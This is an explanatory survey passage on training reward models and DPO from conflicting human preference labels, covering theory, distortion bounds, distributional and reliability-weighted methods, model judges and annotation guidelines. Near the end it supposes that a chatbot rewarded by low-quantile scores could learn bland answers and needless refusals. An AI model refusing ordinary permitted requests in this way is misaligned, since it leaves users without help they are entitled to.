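In the three-answer example, the best single set of scores has an average loss of 0.56 across the three pairs. A model that predicted each pair's true share would have a loss of 0.45, and one that knew each annotator's criterion would have no loss. About a fifth of the 0.56 therefore comes from forcing the preferences into one score per answer, and the rest comes from not knowing each annotator's criterion.

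The bound is weaker than it first appears because Shen and colleagues average each group's choice probabilities over pairs before comparing the groups. Their set-up draws both answers independently from the same language model. If the order of the answers is also random, every group picks the first answer half the time on average, however much the groups disagree about individual pairs. V is then zero, so the bound shows no disadvantage from having groups.

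One remedy is to fit several reward models to the pooled labels at once, with weights that depend on the prompt. The system then learns which of these models to use from a small set of examples with added context. The method has to find groups in the labels from patterns across many pairs.

Shirali and colleagues describe one such pattern. If a single set of Bradley-Terry scores explains the choices among three answers, the product of the shares preferring A to B, B to C and C to A must equal the product for the reverse choices. In the sleep example, the products are 0.6 × 1 × 0.4 = 0.24 and 0.4 × 0 × 0.6 = 0. These differ, so no single set of scores fits, but measuring the difference takes many labels on the same three answers, which most datasets lack.

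### Two labels from the same person

A developer can learn more by keeping track of who made each label. Shirali and colleagues first consider a developer that records only whether two labels came from the same person. They use this information to correct direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model.

DPO has the same problem as a reward model when people differ. It treats the share of people who prefer A as if it came from one person with the average score gap. Because σ is curved, this is wrong. If m is the average gap between A and B across people and V is now the variance of that gap, a closer approximation to the share is

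σ(m) + ½ σ″(m) V,

where σ″ measures how sharply the curve bends. Ordinary DPO leaves out the second term. Shirali and colleagues prove that the usual kind of estimator, which minimises a sum of losses over individual labels, cannot in general recover V from anonymous data.

With two labels per person, a developer can estimate V. Let p be the share of people who choose A, and q the chance that the same person would choose A on two separate occasions. V is then approximately (q − p²) / σ′(m)², where σ′(m) is the slope of the curve at m. In the sleep example, p is 0.6 in both groups. Among the wavering annotators, q is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so the estimate is zero. In the divided crowd, q is 0.6, so q − p² is 0.24. Repeating questions would allow the same comparison, but the developer can avoid this by training a model on different pairs judged by the same person and using it to predict what would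 happen if a pair were repeated.

The correction worked in a small simulation with 40 prompts, 40 possible responses and three types of user. Ordinary DPO favoured a response in the middle, while the policy with the highest average value favoured two responses on either side. The corrected version also favoured the outer responses, and it came closer to the best policy when the researchers made the correction stronger than in their theory.

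The correction does not always help. In the grant example with a benefit of 10 and students who choose by a Bradley-Terry model, the average gap is +1.2 and ordinary training gives −0.34. Starting from equal scores, the corrected version would settle at about −0.55, which is further from the truth. A gap of about +2.5 would fit the corrected formula equally well, but the labels provide no reason to prefer it. The approximation assumes that people's gaps are fairly close to the average, and the low-income students' gap is far from it. When all the gaps are small, the approximation is accurate, but σ is then almost a straight line, so pooled labels come close to ranking answers by average value even without the correction.

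### Learning from unanimous panels

Shirali and colleagues then consider a developer with much more information. They assume that there is a fixed number n of equally common user types, that everyone chooses by a Bradley-Terry model, and that one person of each type labels every pair. The developer can then recover the policy that maximizes average value minus the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. Their proposed loss uses only the pairs on which all n people agree, and multiplies the policy's score gap by n.

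This works because, in the Bradley-Terry model, the odds that one person picks A are e raised to that person's score gap. The odds of a unanimous vote for A against a unanimous vote for B are the product of everyone's odds, or e raised to the sum of their gaps. The logarithm of these odds divided by n is the average gap.

Suppose four students on a panel of five each lose 1 from the grant information and the fifth gains 10. The gaps add up to 6, so unanimous votes for the information are e⁶, or about 400, times as common as unanimous votes against it. Dividing the logarithm of that ratio by five gives 1.2, exactly the average gap. If the fifth student gains only 2, the gaps add up to −2 and the same calculation gives −0.4, so the method can distinguish two cases that can't be told apart from pooled labels.

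But the method depends heavily on the Bradley-Terry model. When the benefit is 10, only about one panel in 190 is unanimous, nearly always because all four high-income students happened to choose the answer that is worse for them. If students always chose the better answer for themselves, there would be no unanimous panels to learn from. The method would also reach the wrong conclusion if each of the five students misclicked 3% of the time, because unanimous votes against the information would become more common than unanimous votes for it.

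The result also gives little support to the common practice of keeping only pairs on which annotators agree, because most projects draw their panels at random instead of including one person of each type. With a random panel of three from the divided crowd, unanimous votes for A and B have probabilities 0.6³ and 0.4³. The logarithm of their ratio is 1.22, three times the gap of 0.41 in pooled labels, so dividing it by three only recovers what was already known. A developer who trains on the unanimous pairs without this correction will exaggerate the majority's preference.

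Shirali and colleagues prove that if there are more than three types of people and each type follows the Bradley-Terry model, any loss in a large class that reliably finds the best policy must ignore every pair with a split vote. This seems wasteful, since those pairs contain most of the evidence about how people differ. The theorem covers losses that add up one term per pair, where each term depends on the prompt and answers only through the probabilities that the trained and starting models give those answers.

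Very different panels can have the same average gap. The average is zero when four mild preferences for A offset one strong preference for B, and also when all five people are indifferent. In both cases the ratio of unanimous votes for A to unanimous votes for B is 1 to 1, but the split votes follow different patterns. A loss that learned from split votes would have to give the right answer for every such panel, and the proof shows that no loss in this class can.

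A developer can avoid the restriction by training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the models' scores. This approach can use every label, but it requires training more models and knowing each annotator's type. Recording the criterion behind each label could provide similar information, at least if the types differ in the criteria their annotators apply.

Shirali and colleagues also tested the unanimous method on Llama-3-8B, a Meta model from 2024, with three simulated types that preferred long, short and medium-length text. Compared with training on pooled labels, the method raised the reward model's agreement with the true average from 89.6% to 93.9% of test pairs, and DPO's from 67.4% to 71.7%. But they resampled the simulated types' votes on each pair until all three agreed, so no pair dropped out. A developer with a real panel would lose most of the contested pairs,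 and this test does not measure how much that would hurt.

### How bad the worst case can be

These examples all use invented values, so they don't show how much a population could lose in general. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) answer this for the worst case in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. They give each user a value u between 0 and 1 for every answer, and assume that the user prefers A to B with probability σ(s × (u(A) − u(B))). The larger s is, the more reliably users choose the answer they value more. (The paper calls this number β, which we used earlier for the penalty strength.) A method's distortion is the highest average value it could have achieved divided by the average it does achieve, for the population where this ratio is largest.

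The grant example fits this model with s = 10. Suppose high-income students value the answer at 0 with the grant information and 0.1 without it, and low-income students value it at 1 with the information and 0 without it. The average value is 0.2 with the information and 0.08 without it. Only 42% of labels favour the information, so a model trained on them leaves it out. The ratio of the two averages is 2.5, and it could rise to about 5, which is half of s, if the minority were smaller and the majority closer to indifferent.

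Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee distortion below about s/2 when each user supplies one comparison. Their main bounds, for large s and unlimited data, are as follows.

| Method | If the model can move freely | If it must stay near its starting version |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Between about s and a multiple of s² | Grows at least exponentially with s |
| Nash learning from human feedback | About s/2 | About s/2 |
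| Any method, with one comparison per user | At least about s/2 | At least about s/2 |

DPO has the same distortion as RLHF in this analysis. An alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat in more than half of comparisons, instead of giving each answer a score. In the three-answer sleep example, it would always give A, which a majority prefers to both B and C. It would still leave out the grant information, because 58% of labels are against it. Its advantage is that it never does much worse than the best possible guarantee.

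RLHF has no such protection when the model must stay close to its starting version, as it does in practice. Its distortion can even exceed any limit based on s if the two answers in a pair are not drawn independently. The answers in the Community Alignment dataset are not independent, because a model wrote each set of four together so that they would differ. Training on the dataset may not cause a large loss, but s alone is not enough to rule one out.

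The bounds describe the worst possible population, so they are little help in estimating typical losses. Gölz and colleagues also treat each prompt separately and assume that the developer has enough comparisons for each one. A real reward model must generalise from other prompts, which could make the losses smaller or larger.

If each user compared the same pair many times, the developer could in theory avoid distortion entirely. Gölz and colleagues point out that a Bradley-Terry fit would then recover each user's values up to a constant, which does not affect the choice of the best answer. In practice, strong preferences would be hard to measure. A student whose values for two answers differ by 2 picks the worse one about once in eight tries, but this falls to about once in 3,000 for a difference of 8 and once in 22,000 for a difference of 10. Distinguishing a difference of 8 from one of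 10 would take thousands of repetitions of a single question.

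## Training experiments on conflicting labels

Real reward models, unlike those in the theorems, are trained on limited data and must score answers outside that data. Several teams have therefore trained reward models on conflicting labels to find out what the models learn.

### Pooling two criteria

Siththaranjan and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind in 2023, alongside their theorem on the Borda count. They trained one reward model on the helpfulness labels in HH-RLHF, one on the harmlessness labels and a third on both. The third model's training data did not indicate which criterion each label was based on. All three were versions of Llama 2 7B, a small model Meta released that year.

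The researchers then tested each reward model on 187 adversarial prompts, each with a safe and an unsafe answer, and counted how often the model scored the unsafe answer higher. They also measured how often its scores matched human annotators' judgments of which answer to an ordinary prompt was more helpful.

| Training labels | Unsafe answer scored higher | Agreement on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
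| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, pooled | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The harmlessness model scored the unsafe answer higher on only 7 prompts, but its accuracy on helpfulness was no better than chance. The pooled model kept most of the helpfulness model's accuracy but scored the unsafe answer higher on 47 prompts. An unsafe answer that does what the user asks often looks more helpful than a refusal, so helpfulness labels raise its score while harmlessness labels lower it.

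Siththaranjan and colleagues had to create part of this conflict themselves. In the original HH-RLHF dataset, most prompts in the harmlessness half try to provoke harmful behaviour and most in the helpfulness half do not, so a reward model trained on both halves learned to tell them apart and apply the right criterion to each. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion, so that the prompt no longer showed which criterion applied. When GPT-3.5 used the same criterion as the human annotator, it agreed with the human label 63% of the time. The 25.1% figure is therefore more relevant to datasets in which annotators apply different criteria to the same kinds of prompt, and is not an estimate of how a model trained on the original HH-RLHF would behave.

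### Predicting a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional reward models, which predict a range of possible scores for each answer. Their mean-and-variance version gives each answer a mean score μ and a standard deviation σ. It treats every judgement as a draw from each answer's normal distribution, with the annotator choosing the answer that draws the higher score. The chance that an annotator prefers A to B is then

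Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The loss for one label is the negative logarithm of this chance for the answer the annotator chose.

In the three-answer sleep example, 60% of annotators prefer A to B, the same 60% prefer A to C, and everyone prefers B to C. No single set of Bradley-Terry scores fits these shares, but giving each answer a standard deviation as well as a mean allows a close fit, with the following values.

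| Answer | Mean | Standard deviation | 1st percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (complete) | 5.5 | 20 | −41 |
| B (short) | 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| C (short and poor) | 0 | 0.2 | −0.5 |

With these values, the model predicts that 59% prefer A to B, 61% prefer A to C and almost everyone prefers B to C. The spread for A is wide because annotators rank it either first or last. Because the labels are pooled, the spread does not show whether individual annotators waver or differ from one another.

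In the categorical version, the model assigns a probability to each of ten evenly spaced scores. The chance that an annotator prefers A is the probability that A scores higher, plus half the probability of a tie.

The predicted spreads also provide a measure of conflict in a whole dataset. Siththaranjan and colleagues calculate

r² = Var(μ) / (Var(μ) + average σ²),

where Var(μ) is the variance of the mean scores across answers. This is the share of the variation in scores that the prompt and answer explain, and hidden context accounts for the rest. In the mean-and-variance version, r² was 0.89 for helpfulness labels, 0.77 for harmlessness labels and 0.53 for the pooled set. The categorical version gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41.

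Pooling the labels lowered r² in both versions of the model, but an r² of 0.53 came from pooled labels in one version and from harmlessness labels alone in the other. An r² value alone therefore does not show whether a dataset mixes criteria. A developer would need to compare it with the value for a similar dataset without the conflict, using the same version of the model for both.

### Choosing answers by their worst scores

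A developer can use the spread of an answer's predicted scores to avoid contested answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues scored each answer by its 0.01 quantile, the value that 99% of its predicted scores exceed. A helpful but harmful answer may have a high mean score, but its scores also vary widely, so its 0.01 quantile is very low.

| Reward model trained on pooled labels | Unsafe answer scored higher | Agreement on helpfulness |
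|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance, scored by the mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, scored by the low quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, scored by the mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, scored by the low quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

When Siththaranjan and colleagues scored responses by the mean, the distributional models did worse than the standard model, so the improvement came entirely from the cautious scoring. With cautious scoring, the categorical model improved substantially on the standard model, making 25 unsafe choices instead of 47. The mean-and-variance model made 38, but with so few prompts, its improvement over the standard model could be chance.

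The low quantile penalises disagreement of any kind. In the sleep example, it would place the complete answer below even C, which nobody ranks first, because 40% of annotators dislike long answers. It would also leave out the Pell Grant information, because most students lose a little from reading it, however much the poorer students would gain. The rule makes sense when people object to an answer because it is dangerous, but it penalises answers in the same way when they object for other reasons.

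Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that a developer who knew the criterion behind each label could train separate models for helpfulness and harmlessness and combine them deliberately. They designed their low-quantile method for data that doesn't record the criterion.

### Detecting pairs that divide annotators

In experiments presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025, Zhang and colleagues studied the natural disagreements in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 rather than a conflict between two known criteria. They trained some standard reward models on the majority's label for each pair and others on every annotator's label, all based on the 2024 model Llama 3 8B. They tested these models on 500 new pairs from each dataset, and also tested two much larger public reward models on MultiPref.

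A useful reward model should predict which answer annotators prefer and also recognise pairs that will divide them. Zhang and colleagues tested how well models detect contested pairs, in which at least one annotator significantly preferred one answer and at least one other significantly preferred the alternative. These made up 11% of pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2. The researchers measured this with AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen contested pair a higher disagreement score than a randomly chosen uncontested one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. A standard reward model does not produce a disagreement score, so they treated a smaller gap between its scores for the two answers as a sign of greater disagreement.

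The standard models scored between 0.40 and 0.49, slightly worse than guessing. Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, one of the large public models, scored lowest, which suggests that its score gaps tended to be bigger on contested pairs.

Training on every label instead of only the majority label did not help either. It made the Bradley-Terry model less confident in general. On MultiPref, the average probability it gave its favoured answer fell from 79% to 67% when annotators agreed on a winner, and from 66% to 58% when most called a tie. The detection score stayed about the same, moving from 0.46 to 0.44.

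One reason may be that a small gap can mean either that annotators agree two answers are equally good or that they hold strong and opposite views. In HelpSteer2, a model that predicted helpfulness ratings from merged labels gave an average gap of 1.57 points on pairs with an agreed winner, 1.34 on contested pairs and 0.86 on agreed ties. A detector that looks for small gaps would therefore pick out the ties first.

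Zhang and colleagues separated these cases with a new loss for the mean-and-variance model. The loss uses the strength of each preference as well as its direction. The model predicts a tie if the two drawn scores differ by less than 0.5, a slight preference if they differ by 0.5 to 1.5, and a significant preference if they differ by more. Training matches these predictions to the share of annotators who gave each label.

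Suppose both answers have the same mean score. If the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 0.3, the model predicts that 90% of annotators will declare a tie. If the standard deviation is 3, it predicts only 13% ties and 62% significant preferences, split evenly between the two answers. The 2023 loss could not use this distinction because it ignored ties and treated slight and significant preferences alike.

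Zhang and colleagues also trained a model for HelpSteer2, which has separate ratings for each answer. The model predicted what share of annotators would give each rating from 1 to 5, and its warning score was high if some annotators were likely to give an answer a 1 and others a 5.

| Reward model | MultiPref: accuracy | MultiPref: detection | HelpSteer2: accuracy | HelpSteer2: detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
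| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance, 2023 loss | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, new loss | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Predicted shares of five ratings | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The new models detected more contested pairs and predicted preferences about as well as the standard ones. No model could reach 100% accuracy, because Zhang and colleagues counted every annotator's label and annotators often disagreed. The 2023 loss did poorly at predicting preferences, although it had worked on HH-RLHF. The two studies used different data, and Zhang and colleagues trained with a much higher learning rate, so the loss itself may not have caused the poor result.

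Even the best detector is weak. Suppose 15% of pairs are contested and a developer sets the detector to catch half of them. If scores for contested and uncontested pairs are normally distributed with equal variance, a detector with an AUROC of 0.65 would also flag about 30% of the uncontested pairs, so only about one in four flagged pairs would be contested. That might be good enough for deciding which pairs to show to more annotators, but it would be a poor basis for deleting pairs automatically.

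### Ratings with more than one peak

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) extends predicted ratings to ordinary preference labels. The reward model gives a probability to each whole rating from 1 to 9, using the language model's probabilities for the nine digits. Training raises the chance that a rating drawn for the chosen answer is higher than one drawn for the rejected answer. The paper argues that this captures disagreement better than a single score because the probabilities can peak at two different ratings. For example, a long answer could get a 9 from people who want detail and a 1 from people who do not.

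But a preference label does not show which answer people disagree about. The model could fit the 60/40 split in the sleep example perfectly by always rating B, the short answer, a 5 and rating A, the long one, a 9 with 60% probability and a 1 with 40%. This would mean that people disagree about A. It could fit the split equally well by always rating A a 5 and rating B a 1 with 60% probability and a 9 with 40%, which would mean that they disagree about B. Comparisons with other answers can narrow down the possibilities, as C did for the mean-and-variance model.

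The paper's largest improvements are in accuracy on benchmarks where a reward model picks the better answer. The best version averaged 68.9% on three of these, against 66.2% for GPT-4o, and the new loss was 1.1 to 2.1 points better than a Bradley-Terry loss on the same base model. The experiments do not test whether the predicted spreads match real disagreement. Part of the training data was UltraFeedback, whose GPT-4 labels contain no human disagreement. To score an answer, the researchers averaged its predicted ratings, which discards any second peak in their distribution.

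### Inferring one true preference

The opposing approach tries to resolve conflicting labels before training. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, assume that every pair has a true preference, which can be for A, for B or a tie. Their method, Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), tries to infer that preference from the labels.

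RGPO estimates how likely each annotator is to give each label for each possible true preference. It uses these estimates to work out the probable true preference for every pair, then uses those probable preferences to update the estimates, and repeats both steps until the numbers settle. An annotator's reliability is their average chance of giving the correct label across the three possible true preferences.

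This can improve on a majority vote. Suppose that two answers give different results for a sum. An annotator who is right 95% of the time picks A, and two who are right 60% of the time pick B. If there are no ties and A and B are equally likely to be correct beforehand, the odds in favour of A are

(0.95 / 0.05) × (0.4 / 0.6)² = 8.4 to 1.

RGPO would therefore side with the one reliable annotator.

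It then drops the pairs it infers to be ties and trains on the rest with DPO or a similar method. Each pair gets a weight that depends on how much reliable annotators agree. The weight is ½(tanh(s) + 1), where s is 1 for a unanimous vote and 0 for an even split. The tanh function flattens the differences considerably, so a unanimous pair gets a weight of 0.88, an even split gets 0.50, and a 3–2 split between equally reliable annotators gets 0.51.

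When Huang and colleagues used s itself as the weight, a 3–2 split counted only 3% as much as a unanimous vote, and the model did no better than one trained with ordinary DPO. They think such small weights made training too weak overall. The contested pairs may also have contained useful information.

The inferred labels contributed more to RGPO's benefit than the weights did. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, Llama 3 8B won 43.7% of comparisons after ordinary DPO on MultiPref and 46.6% after RGPO. It won 45.4% with the inferred labels alone and 42.5% with the weights alone.

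Part of the gain may come simply from removing contested pairs. With a plain vote, 12% of MultiPref pairs were ties. RGPO's estimates put the share at 29%, and the method dropped all of them. For HelpSteer2, the share rose from 12% to 32%. Huang and colleagues say the extra ties are ambiguous pairs on which a plain vote would force a decision. They also tried removing the pairs annotators were least confident about. This alone raised the Arena-Hard result to 45.2%, an improvement about half as large as RGPO's. They did not try removing the same number of pairs with split votes, which would better test whether the reliability estimates matter.

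HelpSteer2 does not identify its annotators, so Huang and colleagues treated each score's position in the data as an annotator, which gave them six stand-ins for about 1,000 people. They found differences between the six and took these as evidence that annotation quality varied. But NVIDIA had added extra annotators mainly when the first three disagreed, so the later positions probably contain more contested answers, and the differences may come from the answers rather than the people. RGPO still improved most results on HelpSteer2, which suggests that at least some of its benefit does not depend on knowing who is reliable.

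### When each approach is right

Reliability weighting suits conflicts caused by slips, where there is a correct label and annotators who often miss it deserve less weight. It can fail badly when annotators apply different criteria.

Suppose five people judge many pairs, each with a long and a short answer. Three always choose the long one and two always choose the short one. If RGPO starts from the majority's labels, it will estimate that the three are always right and the two always wrong. A vote for a short answer would then count as evidence for the long one, because the annotator who cast it is estimated to be always wrong. Every pair would therefore look unanimous and receive the full 0.88. Real annotators who disagree about length agree about many other things, so the effect would be milder but in the same direction.

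Huang and colleagues describe the true preference as a statistical summary and say they do not mean to impose one objectively correct answer. In a summary for general readers, they also acknowledge that "different people may have different standards". But their method cannot represent two standards that are both legitimate, because it can only treat one of them as an error or the pair as a tie.

Distributional models make the opposite error, because they treat annotators' mistakes as differences of opinion. If careless annotators often misjudge long technical answers, the model will predict a wide spread of scores for those answers, and low-quantile scoring will penalize them even though every careful reader likes them.

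RGPO would rate both a careless annotator and one who always picks the short answer as unreliable. A developer could tell them apart by repeating questions, then reduce only the careless one's weight, but none of these training experiments used repeated judgements this way.

### Model judges on contested pairs

Developers usually compare chatbots trained with these approaches by using a model judge, a language model that reads two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. Zhang and colleagues gave such a judge the Arena-Hard instructions and tested it on pairs of answers that already had human labels. The table shows how often it picked a winner.

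| Human labels | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed on a winner | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Agreed on a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Diverging | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Diverging, with significant preferences on both sides | 76.0% | 65.0% |

The judge was as decisive on the most contested pairs as on those with an agreed winner. Zhang and colleagues think it should declare a tie when people are divided. That is debatable, since a judge that picks the majority's choice on a 60/40 pair at least predicts which answer most people prefer. On diverging pairs where one answer complied with a sensitive request and the other refused, the judge chose the complying answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. When both answers refused, it favored those that urged the user to seek professional help (77% to 12%) and tended to reject those that plainly stated an inability to comply (22% to 71%).

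Zhang and colleagues then used their five-rating model to search for contested prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests. They read the 50 prompts with the highest warning scores. In 21 of them, some models had complied and others had refused, and WildBench's judge preferred the complying answer every time. In six underspecified prompts, one model had asked the user to clarify, and the judge preferred another answer in five of them. The sample is tiny, and without a random set of prompts for comparison, it can't show how well the model detects contested prompts. Still, these cases illustrate how a benchmark can penalise a developer for a deliberate policy, such as refusing whenever a substantial minority would object.

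### Effects on the trained model

RGPO is the only one of these methods whose developers report results for chatbots trained with it. They trained Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B with DPO and two of its variants, and tested them on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2. RGPO improved 32 of the 36 results, 15 of them by a statistically significant margin. Ten of those 15 came from one variant, SimPO, which had done very badly on HelpSteer2 without RGPO. There, SimPO cut Llama's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 31.6% before training to 12.3%. RGPO raised it to 25.6%, still below the level before training. Qwen's win rates on AlpacaEval 2 also stayed below their starting level with all three methods on HelpSteer2.

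Both benchmarks use model judges, so a higher win rate means that the judge chose the new model's answers more often. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that such a judge will favor one side when people disagree. The win rate could therefore have risen even if RGPO had trained the model to ignore everyone who wants short answers. Huang and colleagues did not ask the annotators, or anyone else with known preferences, to compare the trained models.

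There is even less evidence about distributional reward models. Siththaranjan and colleagues measured how their reward models ranked existing answers but did not train a chatbot on the scores. Zhang and colleagues leave such training to future work. Results on fixed pairs of answers may not hold in training, because reinforcement learning searches for new answers that score well. A chatbot rewarded according to the low end of each answer's predicted scores might learn to avoid harm, as intended. It might also learn to give bland answers and needless refusals because they seldom divide annotators, or find answers for which the reward model wrongly predicts a narrow spread of scores.

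## Experiments on missing context and incomplete instructions

The training experiments used conflicting labels as given. A developer could instead try to prevent some conflicts by telling annotators more about the user or how to judge. If better-informed annotators agree more often, part of their earlier disagreement came from missing information.

### Adding context to underspecified prompts

Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Evaluations*, looked for underspecified user prompts in five benchmarks, including Chatbot Arena and AlpacaEval. They had GPT-4o sort 3,580 prompts into types, allowing more than one type per prompt. It labeled 76% as open-ended, 19% as subjective, 18% as incomplete and 2% as ambiguous.

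The 76% figure overstates the problem because an open-ended prompt, such as a request to explain how antibiotics work, allows many good answers but can still contain enough information to choose between two of them. In a stricter test, three language models all labeled 1,881 of the prompts (53%) as needing more context. This is still far more than the 7.9% that InstructGPT's contractors marked as ambiguous.

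Malaviya and colleagues supplied the missing context as follow-up questions with answers. For the prompt "Is coffee good for you?", one question asks whether the user has hypertension, and the answer is yes. Language models wrote the questions and the possible answers, and GPT-4o then picked one consistent set of answers for each prompt. The average prompt had about nine questions. People who checked a sample of 154 prompts considered 76% of the questions important and 90% of the answer sets realistic.

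The researchers then compared three conditions. In the first, neither the models that wrote the answers nor the annotators saw any context. In the second, only the annotators saw it. In the third, the models also saw it and could write their answers for that user. For each of three pairs of models, three annotators judged 100 examples in every condition, for a total of 2,700 judgements. Each annotator worked in one randomly chosen condition and could pick an answer or declare a tie.

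The table shows how often an annotator's verdict matched the most common verdict on the same example.

| Models compared | No context | Context for annotators only | Context for annotators and models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 70.7% | 75.0% | 76.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | 66.0% | 71.3% | 74.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | 71.3% | 74.0% | 74.3% |

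When only the annotators saw the context, agreement rose by 2.7 to 5.3 percentage points, but none of the three increases was statistically significant. When the models also saw it, agreement was 3.0 to 8.7 points higher than without context, but only the largest increase was significant.

However, each of these tests is small, and all three pairs point the same way. Giving context only to the annotators raised agreement by an average of 4.1 points across the pairs, with a margin of error of about 3.4 points if all the examples are independent, so it probably helped. Also writing the answers to fit the context added another 1.6 points, which could easily be chance.

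The percentages also overstate agreement, because each verdict counts towards the majority it is compared with. Three people who chose between the two answers by coin toss would score 75%. If they also declared a tie one time in six, they would score 66%, close to the 69% that real annotators averaged without context. The number of unanimous verdicts, which can be inferred from the published figures, is a clearer measure. Across the three pairs, annotators were unanimous on 77 of 300 examples without context, 93 when only they saw it, and 107 when the models saw it too, so even with full context they were split on almost two thirds of the examples.

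### Context or checklist?

The experiment changed the annotators' task as well as the information they had. Those who saw the context had to decide, for each follow-up question, whether each answer met the user's requirement. With nine questions and two answers, that makes about 18 judgements before the overall choice. These judgements could raise agreement by making people read more carefully, or by giving them a tally to follow.

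The checklist could also explain why annotators with context were less likely to justify their choice by style, length or format, and more likely to mention relevance or correctness. Malaviya and colleagues attribute this to the context, but annotators who had just checked 18 requirements would probably have requirements in mind when asked for a reason.

Language models that judged the same kinds of pairs provide a partial control, because their instructions asked only for an overall preference and a justification. Giving context only to the judges raised their agreement by 7.8 to 10.6 points, and all three increases were significant. Context can evidently help without a formal checklist, at least for models, although Malaviya and colleagues suspect that the models go through the requirements one by one anyway. Separating the effects of context and the checklist in people would require a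 group that reads the context without filling in the checklist.

Annotators can agree more about what a described user wants even when users want different things. If annotators were told whether each person who sent the sleep question wanted a quick tip or a full plan, they might agree perfectly on every copy of the question. But a reward model that did not receive the descriptions would still be trained on conflicting labels.

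Annotators may also agree without context because they imagine the same typical user. Malaviya and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro rate how well GPT-4o's ordinary answers suited different people. It gave higher ratings for people from Western cultures, people with middle or high incomes, and young or middle-aged adults. On small samples, people's own ratings correlated with Gemini's at 0.65 for age and 0.53 for culture, but only 0.28 for income, so the result for income is weak. If annotators picture a similar user, they will agree that these answers are good, and their agreement will not show which users the answers suit less well.

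### A ranking that reversed

Context also changed which model won. The table compares GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, two 2024 models, on the examples where one verdict had a clear majority.

| Condition | People: GPT-4o | People: Gemini | People: tie | Model judges: GPT-4o | Model judges: Gemini | Model judges: tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No context | 40% | 49% | 11% | 39% | 53% | 8% |
| Context for annotators only | 41% | 51% | 9% | 54% | 46% | 0% |
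| Context for annotators and models | 53% | 33% | 14% | 68% | 32% | 0% |

Giving human annotators context did not change the ranking when the answers were generic. GPT-4o overtook Gemini only when both models could tailor their answers to the user described. The reversal was therefore probably due more to the answers than to the annotators, with GPT-4o making better use of the extra information. The ranking of Gemma and Jamba reversed under the same condition.

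The numbers are also small, and "reversal" is a strong word for a move from a near tie to a modest lead. Without context, Gemini won 40 examples and GPT-4o won 33. A gap at least that large would arise about half the time if the models were equally good. With context, GPT-4o led 48 to 30, which is stronger evidence of a difference but still borderline.

Unlike the human annotators, the model judges changed their preference when only they saw the context and the answers were written for no particular user. This result came from a much larger set of prompts. A developer who replaces human annotators with model judges should therefore expect the choice of context to matter more. Better models have long since replaced all those in the study, so its rankings are only of historical interest. The distinction between changing what annotators know and changing the answers still applies to any comparison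 of this kind.

### Guidelines that changed or said little

Labelling guidelines can also leave gaps. In the InstructGPT project, Ouyang and colleagues had annotators put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The researchers explain that a different priority in training would have required difficult design decisions, which they left to later work.

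When a user asks for something harmful, an annotator following the training instructions might prefer the answer that complies, while the same annotator following the evaluation instructions should prefer the refusal. Both choices are correct under the instructions in force, but a test that repeated the question after the instructions changed would count the annotator as inconsistent. If the two sets of labels were mixed, the priority behind each label would be hidden context. The simplest precaution is to store the guideline version with every label.

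Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI also dropped a question that proved too vague. They first asked annotators whether an answer was "potentially harmful", which required too much speculation about where and how somebody would use it. They replaced it with narrower questions, such as whether the answer contained violent content or would be inappropriate from a customer assistant. These are easier to judge but cover only part of what "harmful" meant, so better agreement on them would not show that people agreed about harm.

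For the data it released as HH-RLHF, Anthropic instead largely let crowdworkers use their own intuitions about what was helpful or harmful, according to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). It hoped that the "wisdom of the crowd" would make up for lighter checking, but at one stage about 20 people had produced roughly 80% of the data. Anthropic chose which workers to keep mainly by how well they wrote in the conversations, without regard to whether their labels agreed with anyone else's.

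Anthropic gave the crowdworkers one explicit rule, that "lying isn't helpful", but did not expect them to check many facts. The workers often preferred answers with web links that did not work. Some may not have clicked the links, while others may have noticed the error but cared more about the rest of the answer.

Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, while InstructGPT's annotators, who had detailed guidelines, agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. The guidelines may explain part of the gap, but the comparison is poor evidence of how much. The two figures measure agreement between different kinds of people, and the projects used different prompts, models and methods of selecting people. OpenAI also told its annotators to skip prompts whose task was very unclear, which removed some of the hardest cases.

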